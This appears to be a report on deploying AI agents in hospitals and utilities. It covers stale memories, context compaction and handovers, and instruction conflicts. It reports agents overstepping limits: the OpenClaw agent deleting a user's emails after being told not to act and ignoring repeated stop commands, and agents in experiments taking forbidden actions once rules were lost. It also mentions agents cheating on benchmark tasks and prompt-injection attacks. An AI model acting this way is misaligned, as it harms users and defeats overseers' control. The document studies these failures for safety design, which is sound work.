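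The formula suits facts that jump from one value to another. It is less suited to values that drift, such as a potassium level, where a doctor would want to know how far the level could have moved since the last blood test. The calculation is also worthless if software stamps each value with the time it appeared on the screen instead of the time it was measured, because a frozen feed will then always seem a few seconds old.

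### Do models notice that a fact has changed?

An agent that has both an old fact and newer evidence against it still has to connect the two. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. In each one, a user mentions something and later says something else that implies it is no longer true, without pointing out the contradiction. For example, one user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later says he has broken his leg playing basketball. The two conversations are placed among up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chat.

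The researchers tested each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, for instance whether the user still cycled to work. They made a request that assumed the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day. And they asked for help that depended on the new fact without mentioning either fact, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2 percent of the probes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 15.7 percent. Gemini's results varied widely with the type of probe, and with whether the new evidence concerned the same fact (a move from Seattle to Portland) or a different one with a knock-on effect (the broken leg):

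| Probe | Same fact changed | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The low scores in the middle row are the most worrying for operations, because people on duty build assumptions into their requests all the time. A nurse might ask an agent to arrange a transfer "now that bed 12 is free", which may be out of date. These results suggest that the agent might carry out the request even if it could have answered correctly when asked directly whether the bed was free.

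An agent can fail even when its memory system retrieves the new evidence. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory add-ons they tested. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the requests that assumed the old fact, but even then the agent failed 99 percent of the time. When the new evidence first came in, LightMem had often found the matching old entry, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update and left the rest in memory beside the newer facts.

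The researchers also built a prototype, CUPMem, that checks whether related memories still hold when new information arrives. It raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o mini, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. But with CUPMem the model passed only 32 percent of the third kind of probe when the same fact had changed, and 43 percent when there was a knock-on effect. Gemini scored higher on both without any add-on. CUPMem was much better at rejecting an outdated assumption than at getting the agent to act on the new fact.

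*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured agents' actions rather than their answers. The agents used software tools to do customer support, IT operations and personal-assistant work, and a program checked whether each task produced the right result. In the hardest tasks, a simulated user gave the agent a fact, such as the correct setting for a faulty service, revised it in a later session, and then asked for work that required the latest version.

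One kind of memory searched past sessions for text similar to the current request. With it, the small model GPT-4.1 mini had the correct latest value in its context window in 55 sessions but did not act on it in 25 of them (45 percent). Mishra and Mishra treat this rate as an upper bound because, when a person rechecked 100 sessions, the automatic scoring was wrong in seven, and each time it had missed that the agent used the value.

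In many of the failures, the agent received the old and new values side by side with no dates or sources to distinguish them. A memory that overwrites the old value avoids this. On the IT tasks, the larger GPT-4.1 succeeded 45 percent of the time with similarity search and every time with a store that overwrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 95 percent on those tasks with similarity search, but this did not carry over to the personal-assistant tasks, where it reached only 30 percent. In customer support, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-4.1 but showed the same weakness, succeeding 75 percent of the time with similarity search and 100 percent with overwriting.

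Refusing to use a new value is not always a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the latest refund amount correctly but then asked for a supervisor to confirm it, because the only record of the change was in its own earlier messages. This counts as a failure under the scoring, but hospital staff might want an agent to ask for confirmation in that situation.

Adding dates to information may not stop a model from using outdated facts. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) numbered each statement in time order and told the model that a higher number replaces a lower one. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, each answered 74 questions without error when they saw the latest fact and three unrelated statements. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 and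 87.8 percent for Qwen3. Every wrong answer was the obsolete one.

The obsolete facts in that experiment were often true in the real world and the updates were invented, so the models' training favoured the wrong answer and made the task harder than it needed to be. Poikarayil and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of the models' prior knowledge from the effect of the old statement itself. An agent could face a similar problem at a utility whose local procedure differs from the textbook.

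*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests an agent in a board game where mistakes are fatal. The agent crosses a 64-square grid of safe ice and holes. Its memory lists every square as safe or dangerous, but some squares have changed since, so about 14 percent of the entries are wrong in the main version. At every step, the agent can see the whole current grid.

OpenAI's GPT-4o died in 74.4 percent of runs with the outdated memory and in 28.0 percent with no memory. The fatal runs with outdated memory lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for successful ones, which suggests that the agent often walked straight to a hole that its notes listed as safe. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus, which died in 12 percent of runs with the outdated memory and 8 percent with no memory.

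Sun and Zhang then had the model compare its memory with the current grid before moving, and removed the entries the model judged wrong. GPT-4o's death rate fell to 31.6 percent, close to its rate with no memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did slightly better with no memory than with filtered memory. Labelling the outdated entries perfectly did not detectably improve GPT-4o's results any further, so the remaining deaths probably came more from poor route choices than from unnoticed changes.

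Filtering depended on the model reading the current state correctly, and pictures made that much harder. The researchers scored detection from 0 to 1, penalising both missed changes and false alarms. When the grid appeared as an image, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 and GLM-5.1 scored 0.067, although GLM had done well with text. GLM rejected its "safe" entries about 5 percent of the time whether the square in the picture was ice or a hole, and gave fluent reasons for doing so. This is worth testing before an agent is used to read a control room's displays from screenshots.

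A changed fact can also undermine decisions that rest on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe software that stores an agent's memories as a network, with links showing which memories depend on others. If the agent learns that a hotel is sold out, the software marks the old note about vacancies as superseded. It then follows the links, marks the claim that relied on the note as needing verification, and keeps the booking decision only as history. It deletes nothing, so the agent can still look up its earlier information.

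On a test of 300 questions, the system gave 3 wrong answers with this step and 11 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers supplied the links by hand. That would severely limit a personal assistant, since nobody is going to link the facts of a user's life by hand. It matters less for a utility, which already keeps a model of how its lines connect. A hospital could link each potassium order to the laboratory result that justified it.

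### From bicycles and ice to operations

These error rates are not forecasts for a control room. The *STALE* scenarios concern everyday life, and the models had only old conversations to work from, whereas an agent on a ward could query the bed system. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also date from early 2026, and newer models may well do better. Sun and Zhang call their figures lower bounds because they consider the game cleaner than the real world. That is plausible for changes an agent can only partly see, but engineers can also restrict what a real agent remembers, which the game did not allow.

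The IT tasks are the closest to operational work, but they are still short and synthetic, with scripted users. Models can fail to act on correct information even when it is in their context window. This result recurs across different models, tasks and scoring methods, so it generalizes to operational work better than any single number does.

All five experiments also gave the agent some evidence of the change. A frozen feed gives it none, so the experiments are little help in understanding the fault that blinded FirstEnergy. To detect that kind of fault, an agent would need to check a timestamp or a second source, because better reasoning alone would not reveal it.

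### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. Amazon says that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it blames its systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. These incidents were separate from the Kiro outage at Amazon's cloud division.

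Press reports gave AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an early version of an internal document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reference was removed before the meeting. In documents obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

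It is not certain how much damage the wiki advice did. The longest outage, on 5 March, kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, but neither Amazon nor Roytburg links it to the wiki. NDTV reports that customers saw wrong delivery times during a disruption on 2 March, which was caused partly by Amazon's AI tool Q and led to about 120,000 lost orders. If that is right, and Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI tools, the 2 March disruption was probably the wiki incident.

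The arrangement in the Amazon incident was close to advice only, since the AI tool made a recommendation and an engineer carried it out. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice the date of the last edit or a reference to a system that no longer exists. An AI tool's confident answer can leave out both clues. Amazon's statement doesn't include the page's age or the advice itself, so outsiders can't judge whether a date would have warned the engineer.

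### An old plan at AWS

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 involved ordinary automation rather than an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a check that was correct when the software made it but out of date by the time the software relied on it. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software reaches it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which supplies the numerical addresses of the machines behind a name.

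A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest plan, updating one DNS name after another. Before it starts, each Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force.

That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check should have prevented this, but in AWS's words the check "was stale by this time".

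Meanwhile, the faster Enactor had begun a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own. The clean-up deleted the old plan just after that plan took effect. DynamoDB's name now led to no machines. The mismatch also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

New connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the source at 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25, but other services were affected until the following afternoon. One was Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres. Callers heard busy tones or error messages, and some who got through heard silence.

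A second automatic check went wrong that morning. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic across servers, and it tests them continually to remove faulty ones from service. The testing system had started to use new servers before they had received their network settings, so it marked healthy equipment as faulty, removed it, and returned it when the next test passed. Engineers switched off some of the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. to get the working equipment back.

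AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when tests fail. That limit would reduce the harm from acting on a wrong result, though it would not make the tests more accurate.

Programmers call the Enactor's mistake a check-then-act error. Agents have many chances to make it, because a model can take seconds or minutes to reason and a long task can last for hours. Waiting for human approval adds to the delay. If a nurse approves a transfer ten minutes after the agent read the bed's status, the formula gives a 28 percent chance that the status has changed, even though the agent read it correctly. The five experiments did not measure this error, because nothing changed in them while the model was deciding.

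### Dating, limiting and re-reading

Timestamps have to start at the source. A laboratory result needs the time of the blood draw, which may be hours before the result reached the chart. Each program that copies or summarises the value has to pass that time along. For a manual, the useful date is when someone last confirmed the text was right. The date of the last edit can mislead, because correcting a spelling mistake makes an old page look new.

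Software outside the agent, such as the drug cabinet's control software, can then limit how old the data can be for each action and reject any value without a timestamp. Leaving this to the model would be risky, because the Qwen models often chose an obsolete fact they had been told to ignore.

If such limits are too strict, they delay treatment or lead to unnecessary blood tests, and staff will look for ways round them. To set them well, a hospital needs to know how often each fact changes and how much harm an error would do. It can probably get the first from its bed-management logs, but the second is a clinical judgement.

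Reading the value again immediately before acting catches changes that happened during reasoning or approval. It doesn't detect a frozen feed, which returns the same value and so appears to confirm it. The value can also change in the short gap between the last reading and the action. For records held in software, engineers can close that gap by combining the check and the action. For example, the agent can send a single request to assign bed 12 only if it is still free. The database then checks and assigns the bed while blocking other changes to that record.

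A similar condition on each DNS update would probably have stopped the delayed Enactor, because its old plan would have failed the comparison when the Enactor tried to write it. A database can't keep physical conditions from changing, however. A patient's potassium can change while a nurse gives the dose, so the most anyone can do is shorten the time between checking and acting, and look for signs of change.

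An agent can also avoid much of the problem by not storing facts that change quickly. For example, it can store where to look up a bed's status instead of the status itself. Some information, such as what a relative said on the phone, has no live source. For this kind of information, a memory that replaces old facts is safer than one that accumulates them, provided it keeps the earlier versions somewhere for anyone investigating an error.

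### Consequences for the three views

Limiting an agent to giving advice protects less against stale information than it seems to. In the Amazon case, the tool's bad advice affected the website even though an engineer had to act on it first. A person at a patient's bedside can help because they may see something the chart doesn't show. But a person working from the same outdated data as the agent causes delay without contributing new information.

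The available remedies help limited action most, since freshness limits and conditional updates both run outside the model. But they work only for information that has a trustworthy time or a version number, and many wiki pages and phone messages have neither. Approval gates also need a second check of the facts after the person has approved.

An agent that acts without waiting for approval leaves less time for its information to go out of date between reading and acting, so it should make fewer check-then-act errors. But it has to notice outdated information without help, which the models in these experiments could not do reliably. Tane's proposal for thousands of automatic checks would help if the checks read from independent sources, but if they all read the same frozen feed, they would return the same wrong result.

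A hospital or utility could test all this safely by replaying several weeks of its own records in a simulator. Testers would freeze feeds, plant outdated manuals and old memories, and change facts while the agent was deciding. They would run each agent with values alone, then with source timestamps, and then with timestamps and freshness limits enforced from outside the agent. Staff would work through the same cases with and without the agent's advice. Testers would have to count needless refusals as well as harmful actions, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

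The test would have to include about 3,000 such faults, with no harmful action by the agent in any of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that it acts harmfully in fewer than one in 1,000. If agents with timestamps did as well on their own as with outside limits, the case for the agent-first view would be much stronger. If errors stayed low only with the outside limits, that would favour limited action. If staff following an agent's advice made as many stale-data errors as an agent held to those limits, advice only would be slower and give no more protection from this hazard.

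## Do instructions and context survive long tasks and handovers?

An agent with fresh, accurate data can still do harm if it has lost the rule that governs its next action. At noon, the ward nurse told the agent to ask her before releasing anything for one patient. This is a standing instruction, meant to hold for the whole task. By the evening drug round, the agent's record of the day may have outgrown its context window. If so, the software will have shortened the record, and the nurse may have no way to see whether her instruction is still in it.

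### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents shorten their records. The software records every message, model reply and tool result, and sends the whole record to the model at each step. Once the record passes a threshold, for example 95 percent of the context window, the software sends it to the model with a fixed request for a summary, which then replaces the record. When the record reaches the threshold again, the model summarises the earlier summary together with everything added since.

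Before summarizing, Claude Code tries cheaper steps, such as trimming bulky tool results. Some other software keeps only the latest messages, without a summary. The full record often stays on disk, but the agent stops working from it because rereading it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. An agent that always started from the full record would have to repeat that condensing for every request.

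A model that writes a summary for an agent has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice holds the full record and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that would keep Bob's errors below that level.

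A summary must lose some information when the record holds more than the summary has room for, however good the model. A record of *n* unrelated yes-or-no facts can take 2ⁿ different forms. A summary that answers every question about these facts correctly must be different for each form, so it needs at least *n* bits.

Real summaries can do much worse than this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. An agent that needs a long, exact list, such as the circuits locked out for maintenance, should look it up in a database rather than rely on its summary.

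But lack of space doesn't explain the loss of a nurse's instruction that is only a dozen words long. More likely, the instruction is lost because the model writes the summary to help the agent carry on, and the agent can carry on without it. Training may reinforce this. *RECAP* (2026) points out that developers training a model to compact usually base the reward on whether the whole task succeeded, which reveals little about the quality of any single summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a new test of compaction, also measures whether the agent can still finish its task. A summary that leaves out "ask before releasing anything" scores just as well by that measure, as long as the agent completes the drug round.

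### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was sorting her email on a Mac mini. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting them. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. and told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them labelled "Nuclear option". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

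Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the agent wrote afterwards that it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent then "lost my original instruction". Outsiders can't confirm her account without seeing the summary the agent was working from. Another user suggested that she might have given the agent other instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all of those she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out.

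According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the rule, so the answer isn't evidence that the rule was in the context window when the agent deleted the emails.

An experiment modelled on the incident makes her account more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. They ran the test 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Before compaction, the agent made no unapproved deletions in any run. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, and it deleted emails in 30 runs.

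The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 runs. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 runs. In one example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail, so a repeated rule would conflict with the summary's description of the job.

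### What happens when the rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models over 1,323 runs. In a typical run, the agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless requests, and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, such as emailing someone outside the company.

With the rule in view, no model ever broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of runs:

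| Model | Rule never given | Rule in view | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule at all. Chen suggests this happened because the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. But each percentage for a single model comes from only 27 runs, so both differences could be due to chance.

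Whether agents broke the rule depended largely on whether it survived in the shortened context. For five of the models, Chen had another model check if it was still there. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it remained and in 38 percent of the 315 where it was missing. These counts include runs in which Chen had deliberately made the rule harder to keep. But the result was nearly the same when three judging models rechecked 81 compaction runs. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it remained and in 40 percent of the 63 where it was missing.

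Chen also edited summaries to test the cause directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary left it out, and never when Chen put it back. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed record of 5,900 tokens. That record is short by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out agents also neglecting rules in very long records.

GLM's good result in the table came mostly from how it writes summaries. On a narrower set of tasks, it broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A hospital that chooses a model for its good behaviour might therefore lose that advantage if the software uses a cheaper model to write the summaries.

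Compaction raised violations far more for local rules than for general safety norms. Five of Chen's nine tasks used local rules that a model could not have guessed, such as a $100 limit on purchases or a ban on emails in languages other than English, and violations of these rose by 50 percentage points. The other four used general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by 6 points. Models often refuse to break general norms even when no one reminds them. The nurse's instruction is more like the local rules, because a model could not have learned from training that this patient's drugs need her approval today.

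Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. In a separate comparison, the violation rate was 7 percent with a limit of 300 words and 28 percent with a limit of 15. Repeated compaction raised the rate, which reached 78 percent after four rounds. Software that kept only the latest messages did worse than software that wrote summaries. A method that always kept the oldest message prevented all violations, but only because the rule was in that message. It would not have helped the nurse, who gave her instruction halfway through the day.

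### Good scores with missing rules

A developer who watches only the agent's results may never notice this loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents hours-long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers when it compacted early and often, compared with about 0.60 otherwise.

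The agents could recover most of what they needed from their own files, but not the rules, which existed only in the context window. The program-rebuilding task had three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the instructions for the summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

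If each compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, the share left after ten would be

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

or under 2 percent. In fact, about 36 percent remained, so the loss came disproportionately early. The average does mix very different models. Per summary, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The two OpenAI models also compacted more often, so they count for more in the later averages. This probably makes the later losses look larger than they were for any one model, which strengthens the case that most of the damage is early. Someone who checked an agent's first summary against its instructions would catch much of it.

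However, missing rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues therefore show that rules disappear during long, realistic work, but not that agents break them as a result. Chen shows that agents break rules after losing them, but in shorter, staged sessions.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work, such as "ask me first", and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone, such as "don't touch that line".

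This 81 percent is much higher than the figure from Wang and colleagues, who found that summaries kept only 17 percent of the rules they planted. They mostly used smaller models and placed each rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of material, often stitched together from unrelated conversations. When they used 126 real instructions from coding tasks instead, no method kept more than 29 percent. The study that found 81 percent used coding sessions from Claude Code, where many of the instructions described the product itself, which a summary would be expected to mention. A hospital could not assume that either figure would hold for its own agent, but both studies found that instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

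### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wording an instruction more forcefully helps only a little. In one setting, Wang and colleagues found that adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of rules kept from 24 to 38 percent. Rules were usually kept more often when they were given later in the conversation or repeated, although the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions.

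Keeping the rule out of the summary works much better. Chen tested pinning, in which the software stores the exact wording of a rule separately and puts it back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99 percent of similar requests that the rule allowed, so they were not just refusing everything. A larger run also found no violations of pinned rules, but given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4 percent. On a ward where such a rule came up a hundred times a day, that could mean more than one violation daily.

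Many agents already protect the system message, which holds the developer's fixed instructions, in this way. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was there. Violations rose by 50 points when a user had typed the rule during the session and by 45 when it was a memory entry. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote that it had saved her rule to its memory file. That helps only if the software reloads the file after each compaction.

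The system also has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any standing instruction into a separate list. The list captured between 90 and 95 percent of the rules. When the researchers attached it to the summary, the share of test questions on which the agent followed the rule rose from about 54 percent, little better than chance on two-choice questions, to between 93 and 96 percent.

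That small model read only what users had typed. On a ward, a rule may arrive in a chart note or a pharmacist's message that the agent fetched with a tool, and the method as tested would miss it. Pinning also keeps a rule in force until someone removes it, so the nurse's noon instruction could still delay treatment the next day, after the reason for it had passed. Each pinned rule therefore needs an author, a time and an expiry or review date.

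### Handing work to a successor

A handover has the same problem as compaction, but the summary's reader is a different agent or person, who may never have seen the original. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handovers in which a problem is still in the note but is no longer described as a reason to stop.

In one study's simulated office tasks, an agent reviewed a request and correctly found a problem blocking it, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and another agent acted on it without seeing the full policy. In one example, the note described the missing approval as a formality that should not delay the work. The next agent acknowledged that approval was missing but tried to send the document anyway.

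When the researchers passed the original finding on unchanged, the next agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of shortening, the note no longer presented the block as binding in 97 percent of cases, and the agent took a forbidden action in 32 percent. When the note instead put off the question of who was responsible, the agent took a forbidden action in 61 percent of cases. Similarly, FirstEnergy's operators suspected trouble but thought it was somebody else's.

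Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged notes by explicitly stating four things: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime. They ran each repaired note twice, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85 percent to zero. Agents took forbidden actions in 7 percent of runs when the notes didn't say that the action must stop, but took none when any one of the other three items was missing.

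The 85 percent figure overstates the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers had told the acting agent to trust the note and not to let a caveat alone stop it. When they told it to check its authorisation instead, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 percent, even though the notes were just as bad. The next agent in the chain would still inherit a damaged note, however, and might not be told to check.

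For the ward agent, a handover with the four fields might look like this, with two more that the hazards already described make necessary:

| Field | Entry on the ward |
|---|---|
| Stop | Do not release any drug for the patient in bed 12 |
| Condition | The nurse in charge approves the specific drug |
| Who decides | Nurse in charge, by name, or her named replacement after 19:00 |
| Meanwhile | Keep the drawer closed and page her |
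| Source | Her typed message at 12:04, quoted in full; review at shift change |
| Unconfirmed | Potassium command sent at 18:05 timed out; drawer status unknown |

The name of the replacement matters because an instruction to ask a particular nurse is no use once she goes home. Hospitals already use structured formats such as I-PASS when clinicians hand over patients, so staff would not find the idea strange. Before starting work, the person or agent taking over could also state which actions are blocked, which would show whether they had understood the note.

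A handover form can include only what its writer already knows. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested how well agents pass on things they are still working out. The agents played 56 small games with hidden rules. The rules of each game fit into 300 characters, and an agent that received them nearly always won. Liu compared two setups. In the first, one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the second, eight agents took turns playing the game once, each leaving a note of up to 300 characters for the next.

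All six models learned less in a chain of agents that handed over through notes than as a single agent. After eight turns, the chain had reached about the level the single agent reached after four. A chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so replacing one agent with another did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Letting the writer read the full record of all earlier games recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss with the stronger models, in the games where the loss was greatest. Telling the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference.

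This is consistent with the success of the four fields, because the reviewing agents already knew that an approval was missing and a form could preserve that. In the games, no single player had seen enough to work out the rule. Control rooms often face this harder problem. One shift sees an odd voltage reading, the next sees another, and only someone who looks at both will suspect the same transformer. If the first shift leaves its reading out of the summary because it seemed unimportant, the second shift can't make the connection.

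People may be better at passing on what they learn. Liu took the design from a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for one another. The chains improved about as fast as individuals who could keep playing. The two studies used different games and messages, so their results aren't a direct comparison of people and models.

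Liu recommends rewriting a summary of unfinished work from the original record each time. The $13 and 26 minutes in the earlier calculation would make this impractical at every step of an agent's work. The expense would be modest at the end of a twelve-hour shift, but the agent would have to start writing well before the next nurse arrived.

### Instructions or permissions

Yue asked the agent only for suggestions, but she had also given it the ability to delete her mail, and only an instruction in its context window kept it from doing so. If the agent had been able to read her mail but not change it, the worst result of losing that instruction would have been an unwanted list. Limiting an agent to advice gives strong protection against this hazard when permissions enforce the limit, but very little when only an instruction does.

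Even a read-only agent can lead staff to break a rule that the agent has lost. If it recommends the potassium dose without mentioning the nurse's instruction, a colleague who has just come on duty may have no reason to question it. The person most likely to notice a missing instruction is the one who gave it, and that person leaves at the shift change.

For limited action, the research suggests a way to divide up the rules. If breaking a rule could injure someone, the rule belongs in the software that controls the drug cabinet or the circuit breaker. Pinning keeps a rule in view and suits the many smaller instructions that nobody has time to turn into software. The agent can still break the rule, as it did in 13 of the 100 inbox runs after the researchers had repeated it. The practical obstacle is that staff give instructions in passing. The nurse will type a message rather than add a restriction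 to the cabinet unless adding one is about as easy.

Agent-first systems are most at risk of losing instructions because they work for long periods without anyone restating the rules. Permanent rules, such as when to page an engineer, are fairly safe if the software keeps them in the system message. Exceptions that people add during an incident, such as "leave that server alone until I've copied the logs", are more exposed. These are local prohibitions, and they are often the instructions that matter most at that moment.

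A test of these systems would need to last a full shift or longer, since short trials can miss the fault, as Yue's weeks with a small inbox did. Testers could replay a real shift on a simulated ward and plant instructions at different hours, some typed by staff and others buried in chart notes. They would later cancel a few instructions to see whether the agent kept following them. The agent would go through several compactions and at least two handovers before anyone asked it to do something forbidden.

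The most useful test would compare pinned text with a check in the cabinet's software. If agents with pinned text broke rules rarely enough for the ward to accept, they could safely take on far more work than anyone has time to write software checks for. If they still broke the pinned rules, better summaries would not be enough, and any action that could hurt a patient would need the software check. Nurses should work the same simulated shift with their usual handovers, because they forget instructions too, and without their error rate a hospital could not tell whether the agent had made the ward more dangerous.

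## Which instruction does an agent follow when instructions conflict?

Even when an agent still has every instruction in its context window, it has to choose which to follow if they conflict. On the ward in the earlier example, the doctor's order for potassium reads "continue" and the pharmacist's note reads "hold". If a summary happened to drop one of them, the conflict would no longer appear in the agent's context.

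Such conflicts come in several kinds, shown here with invented cases:

- **Different authority.** During a chemical leak, the fire commander orders an agent to send a message telling a district to evacuate. A junior police officer asks it to tell the same people to stay indoors.
- **Old order and new order.** At 14:00 a grid controller orders an agent to close a circuit breaker. At 14:20 her replacement orders it to leave the breaker open.
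- **General protocol and specific exception.** A hospital's protocol calls for a large volume of fluid for every patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A heart specialist has written that one patient should have much less.
- **Instruction and live data.** A switching order tells the agent to energise a power line. A sensor shows that the line is still connected to earth, as crews leave it while they work.

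Rank settles only the first of these cases. The two grid controllers have the same rank, and the heart specialist may be junior to the committee that wrote the protocol. The sensor has no rank, but its reading is evidence that the writer of the switching order wrongly assumed the line was clear.

### How developers train models to rank instructions

Developers began ranking instructions mainly to stop attacks, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ranked the developer's system message highest, the user's messages next and the output of tools last.

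Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, gave the parts different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed. The trained model's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63 percent, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

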